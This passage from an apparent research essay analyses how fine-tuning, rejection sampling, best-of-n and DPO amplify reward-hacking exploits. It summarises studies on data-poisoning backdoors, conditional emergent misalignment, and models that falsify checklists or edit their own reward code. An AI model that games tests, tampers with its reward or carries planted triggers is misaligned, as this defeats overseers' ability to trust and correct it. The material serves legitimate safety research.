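Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures for one epoch. They then asked broad questions unrelated to code and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice. Researchers call this spillover from the insecure code emergent misalignment. It differs from exploiting a reward, but the design shows how an average can mislead.

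In mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the shares were 22.3% and 31.2% with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%. More than quadrupling the proportion of insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate by only about an eighth, probably because the coding examples were all insecure in every mixture, so changing the mixture didn't change how frequent insecure code was within coding contexts.

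This can easily be missed in an average over a broad test set. If 5% of the test prompts had looked like code, the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would have scored under 1.5% overall.

The difference between contexts can also be subtler than code versus chat. In another of their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes, and the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

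Later training on benign data can hide the problem in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues after training on 10,000 benign chat examples.

Backdoors are an extreme case of behavior that depends on context. An attacker plants a behavior in the training data so that a particular trigger phrase sets it off. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents in which gibberish followed the trigger. In every model, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest model trained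 on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the same kind of request without one. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

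This makes sense if the model matches the frequency of the bad behavior in each context, because every example with the trigger shows it. The target in that context is 100% no matter how much other data surrounds it, and the number of examples determines how far training moves the model toward it. The result would be very strange if the model matched the frequency in the whole dataset, which fell by a large factor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, since packing more poisoned examples into each batch made each one less effective.

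They tested only simple backdoors, and further training on clean data slowly weakened them. Exploits also lack a trigger phrase that an attacker chose to be unmistakable, though their prompts may contain something nearly as distinctive. In the arithmetic game, for example, the prompt includes a test file that the model can edit. If every such prompt in a large dataset is paired with an exploit, training pushes the model toward exploiting 100% of the time when the file appears, even if exploits are a tiny fraction of the data.

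### Deleting exploits and correcting them

If exploits and honest solutions answer the same kind of prompt, deleting exploits lowers the target exploit rate almost in proportion to the number deleted. Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% and 20% exploits. Deleting 90 of the 100 exploits in the 5% set would leave 10 in 1,910 examples, or 0.52%, a nearly tenfold reduction. Replacing those 90 with honest solutions would lower the rate to 0.5%, exactly a tenth of the original.

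Deleting nine tenths of the exploits always cuts their odds tenfold, but it lowers the target by a smaller factor when exploits are common, because the dataset shrinks too. In a set that is half exploits, the target falls from 50% to 9.1%.

A lower target can also reverse the direction of training. A model that starts at 1% rises toward 5% on the original data but falls toward 0.52% on the cleaned data. Under policy gradients, cutting the starting share tenfold only delays the exploit's takeover in Case B.

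All of this assumes that the dataset still contains honest answers to the same kind of prompt. If every example in some context is an exploit, deleting nine tenths of them leaves exploits at 100% of the examples in that context, and the model just trains on fewer of them. In the pretraining experiment, a filter that caught nine tenths of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, which is still enough to plant the backdoor.

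In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deleting demonstrations of reward hacking with correcting them. One experiment mixed 605 demonstrations from the *School of Reward Hacks* dataset (Taylor et al., 2025) with an equal number of benign examples. Training Qwen2.5-14B on the mixture raised its score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5, measured on 150 held-out tasks. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations changed the score by 0.2 points. Replacing the same quarter with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points.

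The frequency of hacks within the context explains the direction of both results. After deletion, every remaining example from *School of Reward Hacks* was a hack, but after replacement only three quarters were. If the effect were proportional to that frequency, replacement would have removed a quarter of the increase, or about 11 points. The estimated reduction is twice that, but with three training runs per condition, its 95% interval extends from 7.9 to 34 points.

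The main experiment has more conditions. Epifano mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many benign chats and measured misaligned answers to broad questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did. The shares of bad advice in this table are calculated from the sizes of the datasets:

| Change to the bad medical advice | Share of all examples | Share of medical examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
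| None | 50% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Delete 25% | 43% | 100% | 26.8% |
| Delete 50% | 33% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Correct 10% | 45% | 90% | 24.8% |
| Correct 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 19.5% |
| Correct 50% | 25% | 50% | 14.1% |

The misaligned share follows the third column much more closely than it follows the second. When half of the medical advice is corrected, the share falls by almost exactly half.

This fit is partly luck. Epifano also replaced a quarter of the bad advice with the same number of correct answers to new medical prompts. Bad advice again made up 75% of the medical examples, but 23.1% of the model's answers were misaligned instead of 19.5%. Using a language model's answers on subjects like bicycles and pets as the replacements gave a rate of 21.8%, even though all the remaining medical advice was bad. Good examples evidently affect behavior well outside their own subject, which a separate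 target for each context can't explain.

The choice of examples matters too. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless chats, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. They then tried various methods of finding the documents responsible, deleting half of the mixture each time. One method removed 4,249 of the risky examples and reduced misalignment to 12.2%. Another removed only 4,058 but reduced it to 6.1%. Using a language model as judge removed 5,837, and misalignment fell to zero. Random deletion kept the proportions the same and still reduced misalignment to 13.9%, probably because the model had less training.

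There also seem to be thresholds. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of incorrect answers in fine-tuning data for coding, finance, health and law. According to Epifano's summary, at least half of the answers had to be correct for the model to recover its performance in the subject. If the model were only matching the frequency of correct answers in its data, its performance would improve steadily as that frequency rose.

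### Prompts and exploits missing from the data

Cross-entropy training sets a target only for the examples in the dataset. The model's behavior on anything else depends on how it generalizes, which varies greatly between models.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker and put hints in the problem descriptions that a model could use to work out the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned several models for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the checker in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

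The training examples were all exploits, so frequency matching would predict a rate near 100%. Neither model came close on the new kinds of exploit. The two models differed mostly in their tendency to use exploits, since they were equally good at finding them on request. Fine-tuning mainly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

The size of the effect also depends on how many parameters training can change. Epifano trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Training the smallest kind, at a single layer, on medical advice had been enough to produce misalignment, but in a calibration test this kind raised the hacking score by only 17 points. The larger adapters used in the main hacking experiment raised the score by 43 points.

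Fine-tuning a model on data that contains no examples of a behavior can fail to remove it. Rosser and Lee tried to stop a partly trained version of OLMo 3, an open model, from using bold text by removing bold formatting from every fine-tuning document, but the model used bold as often as before. For six of the seven behaviors they studied, deleting the documents that seemed most responsible was generally no better than deleting documents at random; the exception was refusing harmful requests. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. None of the seven behaviors was an exploit, but the same explanation could well apply to exploits. According to *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, frontier models already exploit some tasks without any fine-tuning.

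Training on honest solutions can even increase reward hacking. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged hacking to generate ten solutions to each coding problem. They kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned models on the remaining 146 examples without the encouraging prompt. GPT-4o hacked more often afterward. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a great deal, hacked less, but still more than after training on the same kind of data with the original prompt left in.

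The answers were honest, but about half of the reasoning traces before them mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The cross-entropy loss includes the reasoning tokens, so the model learned to reproduce these statements at roughly their frequency in the data. For a model that rarely thought about the tests before, this plausibly increased hacking more than the honest answers reduced it. The researchers haven't yet isolated this effect by training on the answers alone.

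## Rejection sampling and expert iteration

Rejection sampling is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, after a filter has discarded the ones that fail. One round multiplies an exploit's share of the responses by a factor that is larger on harder prompts. Further rounds may leave that share unchanged or raise it to nearly 100%, depending mostly on whether the filter ranks exploits above honest solutions.

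### Dividing by the pass rate

Write s for the pass rate, the share of responses to a prompt that pass the check. The filter removes the failures and leaves the passing responses in their original proportions, so an exploit with share p before filtering has this share afterward:

share among kept samples = p / s

In Case A, 30% of responses pass, and exploits rise from 1% of all responses to 3.3% (1/30) of the kept ones. In Case B, only the exploits pass, so they rise from 1% to 100%.

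*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same division for math problems with known answers, treating the model's reasoning as a hidden variable. A filter that checks only the final answer also passes responses that reach it by bad reasoning. STaR, an older method, encourages such responses by putting the answer in the prompt when a problem is difficult. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models often wrote wrong reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

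Fine-tuning on the kept samples moves the model's exploit share toward p/s, so a single round multiplies that share once, by up to 3.3 in Case A and 100 in Case B.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating successes exactly can never lower performance, and that when the method fails, the failure is visible because the policy hardly changes. But "performance" here means the reward that the filter measures. With a pass-or-fail reward, the relative improvement in one round is 1/s − 1. This is 2.3 in Case A and 99 in Case B, so by this measure the model that learns only to overwrite its tests improves far more.

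### Hard prompts in the pool

Developers rarely fine-tune on one prompt at a time. They pool the kept samples from thousands of prompts, and the rule for how many to keep from each one can change the exploit's share of the pool more than tenfold. Take three prompts on which the model exploits equally often:

| Prompt | Honest successes | Exploits | Pass rate | Exploits among kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
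| Easy | 60% | 1% | 61% | 1.6% |
| Hard | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Suppose the developers draw 100 responses to each of the three prompts and keep every response that passes. On average, they keep 61, 2 and 1 responses, for a total of 64. Three of the 64 are exploits, or 4.7%. The pool looks fairly clean because the easy prompt supplies nearly all of the data.

The result is very different if the developers set a fixed quota and sample each prompt until they have four passes. Each prompt then supplies a third of the pool, and the exploit's share is the average of the last column, 50.5%. This also takes far more sampling: about 7 responses for the easy prompt, 200 for the hard one and 400 for the unsolvable one. A compromise is to draw 16 responses to each prompt and keep one pass if there is any. The hard prompt then contributes a sample 28% of the time and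 the unsolvable one 15% of the time, and exploits make up about 21% of the pool.

Quotas make sense when the check is reliable. Yao and colleagues point out that drawing the same number of responses to every prompt biases the kept data toward easy prompts. Their method draws more responses where passes are rare and divides each prompt's contribution by its number of accepted responses, which has the same effect on the exploit's share as a quota. The method made training on math problems two to four times faster. In an environment with a loophole, however, the extra weight goes to the prompts on which most passes are exploits.

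For a model that distinguishes between the prompts, the targets are 1.6%, 50% and 100% under every rule. The rule only changes how much training goes toward each. A model trained on a pool with 4.7% exploits can still learn to exploit every problem it can't solve.

Removing duplicates changes the exploits' share again. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, keep one copy of each distinct success so that a molecule generator doesn't collapse onto a few molecules. In Case A, 1,000 responses contain about 10 exploits and 290 honest solutions. If the exploits are all the same line and the honest solutions all differ, removing duplicates lowers the exploits' share from about 3.3% to 0.3% (1 of 291). But the arithmetic game has few distinct solutions. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, 3 × 5 + 7 can be written in only four orders.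 If responses count as duplicates whenever their submitted lines match, four honest solutions and one exploit remain, and the exploit's share rises to 20%.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, but developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected responses, as Meta did with Llama 2.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of the winner. A response wins if all n samples score no higher than it does and at least one of them is that response. If exploits outrank everything else, an exploit wins whenever the n samples contain at least one, so its new share is

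1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If exploits always outscore other responses, the chance that best-of-n sampling selects an exploit equals the chance that a GRPO group of n responses contains one. When each response has a p = 1% chance of being an exploit, this probability is 14.9% for n = 16 and reaches one half at n = 69. It can never exceed n × p, the average number of exploits in n samples, because the selected response is one of those samples.

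The limit of n × p holds for any way of choosing one response from n, even a noisy one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models people who pick one of several generated images and are more likely, but not certain, to pick better ones. It shows that their choices also multiply an image's probability density by less than the number of options.

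The formula covers Cases B and C, in which exploits have the highest reward. In Case A, exploits tie with honest solutions. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the exploit's share is (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), which is 2.5% for n = 4 and approaches 3.3% as n grows. Best-of-n returns a sample even when every sample fails, so in Case B best-of-16 returns a failure 85% of the time. If the developers also require the winner to pass, all the kept data are again exploits.

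Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-n by its KL divergence from the original model, which many papers give as log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and credit it to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every response is very unlikely, but can be far off otherwise. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In Case B, with n = 16 and random tie-breaking, the true divergence is 0.27 and the formula gives 1.84.

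Even an exact divergence only loosely constrains the exploit share. A policy with a divergence of 1.84 from the Case B model could have an exploit share anywhere from zero to about 55%, depending on which responses became more likely.

Gao and colleagues found a related problem when comparing best-of-n with PPO. They trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which stood in for human judgment, and optimized a language model against the small ones. With both methods, the larger model's score rose and then fell. For the same change in score, PPO produced a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did. PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-n's grows only with log n. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they used the small reward model's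 score as the measure instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak on the larger model's score.

The comparison dates from 2022 and measures average scores, so it doesn't show how common any particular exploit is. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends it to the amount of data used to train the reward model. In its experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of either log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or the KL divergence, whichever was smaller. This held for best-of-n and for directly reweighting the policy. If n is larger than the data support, increasing it further risks selecting for the reward model's mistakes. If the model can overwrite its test suite, more comparisons would not close that loophole.

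### Repeating the rounds

Expert iteration draws new samples from the newly trained model and filters again. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyze a general version in which each round multiplies a response's probability by its reward r(y) divided by the average reward r̄:

πₖ₊₁(y) = πₖ(y) × r(y) / r̄ₖ

This is the discrete counterpart of the replicator equation for policy gradients. After k rounds, the probability of a response y is proportional to its starting probability times r(y)ᵏ.

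In Case A, r(y)ᵏ is 1 for every passing response and 0 for every failure, whatever k is. The first round removes the failures, which raises the exploit's share to 3.3%. The share stays there in the second round because every response now passes. Ferbach and colleagues prove the general result that, in their model of how responses are chosen, repeated retraining converges to the starting distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward.

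In Case C, where an exploit earns 1 and an honest solution 0.8, developers can weight each kept sample by its reward, as in reward-weighted regression, whose convergence *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) establishes. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions then grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, per round. It starts at 1 to 29 and reaches 1 to 1 after ln 29 / ln 1.25, or about 15 rounds. Other selection rules give very different results on the same prompt:

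| Round | Keep rewards of 0.8 or more, equal weights | Weight by reward | Keep the best of 4 | Keep rewards above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 47.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 7.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 24.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 3.3% | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |

The two columns with a fixed threshold differ only in whether honest solutions meet the threshold. A developer who wants better data might raise it from 0.8 to 0.9 and thereby remove every honest solution. Russo warns more generally that thresholds on the return can amplify improvement but may cause misalignment with the true objective.

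Compounding is clearest in the best-of-4 column, where the share nearly quadruples in each of the first two rounds. Three rounds of best-of-4 give the same share as one round of best-of-64, because each round raises the chance of drawing no exploit to the fourth power. The three rounds need 12 samples per prompt instead of 64, since each later round starts from a model that already exploits more often.

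The size of the exploit's advantage matters only when rewards set the weights. If honest solutions earned 0.99 instead of 0.8, reward weighting would need about 335 rounds to reach parity, but the best-of-4 column would not change. Brun and Sun's general upper bound on the number of rounds also depends on the ratio between the best and second-best rewards. For exploits to reach 90% in Case C, their bound is 39 rounds, and the exact calculation gives 25.

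All of these figures assume that the model reproduces the kept data exactly after each round. If a round is instead one small gradient step, supervised fine-tuning changes the logit of a passing response with probability pᵢ in proportion to pᵢ/s − pᵢ, where s is the pass rate, and that of a failing response in proportion to −pᵢ. These are the plain policy gradient's changes divided by s, so the model follows the same path at a different speed, and in Case A the exploit eventually declines. Fitting each round's data thoroughly therefore leaves more exploits in Case A than taking a single small step before sampling again.

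Dividing by the pass rate also removes most of the slowdown that rarity causes under a plain policy gradient. In Case B, every kept sample is an exploit, however rare exploits are. With small steps, an exploit rate that starts at 0.1% needs 1.4 times as many updates to reach one half as one that starts at 1%, compared with 9.4 times under the plain policy gradient. But finding each kept sample takes ten times as many responses at 0.1% as at 1%.

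Compounding can also occur with a pass-or-fail reward if training on some prompts makes exploits more common on others. Suppose that training on Case B prompts makes exploits as common as honest solutions on Case A prompts, as in the earlier example with a shared logit term. Half of the samples that the next round's filter keeps from Case A prompts are then exploits, instead of 3.3%. The 3.3% limit holds only if training on other prompts does not change the ratio of exploits to honest solutions.

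### Checks between rounds

In expert iteration, developers can inspect the kept data between sampling and training. If they find and delete some of the exploits in every round, the deletions compound too. In Case C with reward weighting, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest solutions by 1.25 times the fraction of exploits that developers miss, so the exploit declines if they catch more than 20% each round. With best-of-4, the exploit's share nearly quadruples per round at first, so they have to catch about 75%.

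Deletion can't help when all the kept samples are exploits, as in Case B or with a threshold above 0.8. It also helps less than expected from these figures if the inspection always misses the same kind of exploit. That kind keeps growing at its full rate and eventually replaces the kinds that the inspection catches.

Another option is to mix in data from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that a model retrained on a mixture of curated and reference samples stays within a bounded distance of the reference. In Case C, if each round's data are half unfiltered responses from the starting model and half best-of-2 winners, the exploit's share settles at 10%. With best-of-4 winners, it settles at about 46%. The unfiltered responses limit the exploit's share, but they are mostly failures and make up half of the training data.

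### RAFT against GRPO

These derivations suggest that repeated filtering should behave much like reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two on math problems. They call repeated rejection sampling RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In each iteration, the model answered 1,024 problems four times each and trained on the correct answers. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for small changes in the model between sampling and training and clips large updates.

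They report average accuracy on three math benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ comes within a point of GRPO on both models, even though it trains only on correct answers. To find out why GRPO did better than REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features to REINFORCE one at a time on the LLaMA model. Discarding prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest gain. Discarding prompts whose four answers were all correct did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

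In their version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer has a reward of −1 with no baseline subtracted, so a group of four wrong answers makes all four less likely without indicating a better one. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, and neither does RAFT, which has no correct answer to keep. On a Case B prompt, GRPO and RAFT would therefore get a signal only from groups that contain an exploit. If a group contains one exploit and three failures, both methods make the exploit more likely. GRPO gives the exploit a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, while RAFT gives them 1 and 0.

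RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses are. Training only on successes narrowed the responses quickly, which left less to discover later. This narrowing could plausibly make RAFT faster than GRPO at amplifying an exploit that appears in the early rounds, and less likely to find one afterward. The experiment measured accuracy, not exploits, so it can't confirm either effect.

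### Exploits that plain sampling doesn't find

Like policy gradients, expert iteration can't amplify an exploit that never appears in the samples. Two studies from 2024 show that results can depend heavily on whether the first few exploits appear.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a sequence of tasks that the models could game. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports that those models generalized from simple flattery to tampering with their own reward. It adapts the sequence for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using one round of expert iteration per task.

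The model first had to agree with a user's philosophical views, then overrate a user's bad poems. In the next two tasks, it could earn a high reward only by falsely reporting that a checklist was complete. In one version, a note in the checklist warned that the user would double-check. In the last task, which the researchers used only for testing, the model could edit the code that computed its reward. After each training task, the researchers fine-tuned the latest model on the responses that scored above a threshold. They stopped a run if fewer than ten responses met this criterion.

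A high reward required gaming the task, so every kept sample was an exploit, as in Case B, but exploits were hard to find. Before training, GPT-4o-mini never falsified either version of the checklist in 10,240 attempts. With standard sampling, two of the three runs ended after the poems because they produced too few successes on the first checklist task.

The other condition gave the model up to five consecutive attempts in the same context. After each failure, the model saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to do better before trying again. Both conditions had the same budget of output tokens. Two of the three runs with reflection completed all the training tasks, and both resulting models edited their own reward code on very rare occasions. None of the models trained with standard sampling did so. The evaluation gave every model a single attempt without reflection, so the behavior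 had carried over into ordinary use.

Reflection avoids the limits on best-of-n. In a separate test without training, GPT-4o-mini falsified the no-warning version of the checklist in 2% of its reflective sequences. Zero successes in 10,240 single attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. The later attempts in a reflective sequence come from the same model, but their context makes the exploit much more likely. Fine-tuning on the successes can then give the exploit a substantial probability in the ordinary context, where it was initially so rare that plain rejection sampling would probably never have amplified it.

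Judging by the numbers of training samples, exploits also seem to spread quickly once a model has found a few. In the one standard run that got past the first checklist task, the model produced 19 successes with a budget of 1.5 million output tokens. After fine-tuning on these, it produced 342 successes on the second version with a budget of 100,000 tokens. If the run used its full budgets, successes per token rose about 270-fold. In the two runs with reflection that got this far, the increases were about 50-fold and 100-fold. Some of these increases may come from differences between the two versions of the checklist, or from shorter responses after training.

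McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that reflection leads to worse exploits is weak, because they used one small model and three runs per condition. Their environments also had no honest way to earn a high reward, which is unusual in real training. They note that Denison and colleagues got very similar results from a version of the curriculum that partly corrects for this. Each task had only one round of sampling and training, so the experiment shows exploits spreading from one task to the next, but not how their share would change over repeated rounds on the same prompts.

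## Preference optimization on fixed and on fresh pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. How often a model produces an exploit after DPO depends mainly on how often exploits are the preferred response in their pairs, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it depends on how often exploits appear in the training data. A fixed set of pairs can therefore make a rare exploit common without compounding. Fresh pairs add compounding, and updating the reference policy between rounds raises the limit on the exploit's share of responses.

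### From the loss to a multiplier

For a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(βm)

m = log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π_ref is the reference policy, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. The margin m is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. It starts at zero because the model and the reference are initially the same.

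*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retraces the derivation of the DPO loss above. The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a reference penalty is π_ref × exp(r/β), up to a normalizing constant, so any policy implies a reward r. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability that one response beats another as σ(r₁ − r₂). Substituting the implied reward cancels the constant and leaves the DPO loss. DPO thus fits a reward model to the pairs, with the policy itself as the reward model.

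Suppose that an exploit wins a fraction w of its comparisons with other responses, and let m be its margin over them. Each win pushes m up by β(1 − σ(βm)), and each loss pushes it down by βσ(βm). The average push is

β × (w − σ(βm))

It vanishes when σ(βm) = w, which means m = (1/β) × ln(w/(1 − w)). At the optimum, then,

new odds = old odds × (w/(1 − w))^(1/β)

The formula requires that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the pairs cover every kind of response, connecting them all through comparisons. It also assumes that the exploit has the same win rate against every other kind of response. If the exploit beats failures more often than it beats honest solutions, the formula applies separately to its odds against each.

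For an exploit that starts at 1% of responses, the formula gives these shares:

| Exploit's win rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.02% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.51 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 0.55 | 1.5% | 7.0% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 45% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Because the exponent is 1/β, a slight preference among human or automated labelers can become a very strong preference in the model. With β = 0.1, winning six comparisons in ten multiplies an exploit's odds by about 58.

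The number of pairs that contain an exploit affects only the speed of training. If one pair in fifty contains an exploit, the gradient is a fiftieth as large as if every pair did, but it reaches zero at the same margin. The exploit's final share still depends on its starting share, because the formula multiplies the starting odds. With w = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 0.1% ends at 5.5%, and one that starts at 10% ends at 87%. Supervised fine-tuning would move both toward the same frequency.

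With fixed pairs, the push on the log-odds doesn't depend on the exploit's current share. The push is largest at the start and weakens as the margin approaches its target. Early in training, the exploit's share may still appear to compound, as it can in supervised fine-tuning.

### Win rates from a handful of comparisons

The optimum depends on the win rate in the dataset, which for a rare exploit may rest on very few comparisons. If exploits make up 0.1% of responses, the 10,000 responses in a set of 5,000 random pairs contain about ten. If there are exactly ten, each paired with a non-exploit, and the labelers have no preference, the exploits still have a 38% chance of winning at least six comparisons. Six wins are enough to raise the exploit rate at the optimum from 0.1% to 5.5% with β = 0.1.

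Wrong labels have a similar effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that flipping one label in a simplified form of DPO shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the current policy is. The shift is constant because, in the average-push calculation, changing a loss into a win replaces −βσ(βm) with β(1 − σ(βm)), and the difference is always β. Ten flipped labels among a hundred comparisons can raise a win rate from 0.5 to 0.6, but their contribution does not grow as the exploit spreads. The proof covers log-linear policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. In a neural network, the shift generally changes as the parameters do.

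At a starting share of 0.01%, the same 10,000 responses contain one exploit on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. If there are none, DPO gets no direct information about exploits, and their probability can change only as a side effect of training on other responses.

### Exploits that always win

Labels often come from a score rather than from people, and then one side may win every time. In Case B, an exploit passes the test and everything else fails, so w = 1 and the formula has no finite answer. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the final share of exploits depends on when training stops. With β = 0.1 and exploits starting at 1% of responses, the loss on these pairs starts at 0.69. Exploits make up 6.7% of responses when the loss reaches 0.6, 43% at 0.5, and 92% at 0.4. Someone watching only the loss could easily mistake 0.4 for an early stage of training.

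Sun and colleagues describe DPO as having an infinite target margin and list variants with finite ones. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the loss with the squared distance between m and 1/(2β). If an exploit always wins and β = 0.1, its odds multiply by e⁵, or 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%. With a win rate of 0.6, IPO's optimum is 2.7%. (β plays a somewhat different role in the two losses, so these figures don't show which is safer in practice.)

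Another variant, cDPO, treats each label as correct with probability c. With c = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the target margin for an exploit that always wins is finite, but reaching it still multiplies the exploit's odds by about 3.5 billion. A finite margin therefore offers little protection unless it is small.

In Case C, the exploit earns a reward of 1 and an honest solution earns 0.8. If developers label pairs by which response scores higher, the exploit wins every comparison. It would still win if honest solutions earned 0.99, because ranking discards the size of the difference, as best-of-n sampling does.

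Case A is more complicated because exploits and honest solutions tie, so a pass-or-fail check pairs each only with failures. If label noise gives both a win rate of 0.9 against failures, training multiplies their odds by the same factor, and the exploit ends at 3.3%. If both always win, there is no finite target, and frequency matters again. Honest solutions supply 29 of every 30 chosen responses, so training pushes them up more often and they tend to increase their lead.

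### Probability outside the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each have a probability of 10% under the reference model. Moving them to 20% and 2% gives the same loss as moving them to 5% and 0.5%. In the second outcome, the chosen response has become less likely, and the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 80% to 94.5%. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. If those other responses include exploits, training can amplify them even when the training pairs contain none.

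If each response has its own logit, a gradient step on a preference pair raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, so it cannot lower the chosen response's probability. Responses outside the pair become more likely if the rejected response is more common than the chosen one, and less likely if it is less common. In real models, the chosen response can lose probability only because responses share parameters.

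Even in the simple version, removing exploits from the data affects the two cases differently. If developers remove all exploits from the pairs in Case A and train on honest solutions against failures, the exploit's share rises to 1.1% while failures are more common than honest solutions, then declines toward zero. In Case B, removing the exploits leaves no passing responses to pair with failures, so the prompt drops out of training.

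The evidence on displacement in online training is limited but fairly reassuring. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on math problems with fresh pairs and added a term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. The term didn't help, which they attribute to those probabilities not having fallen much without it.

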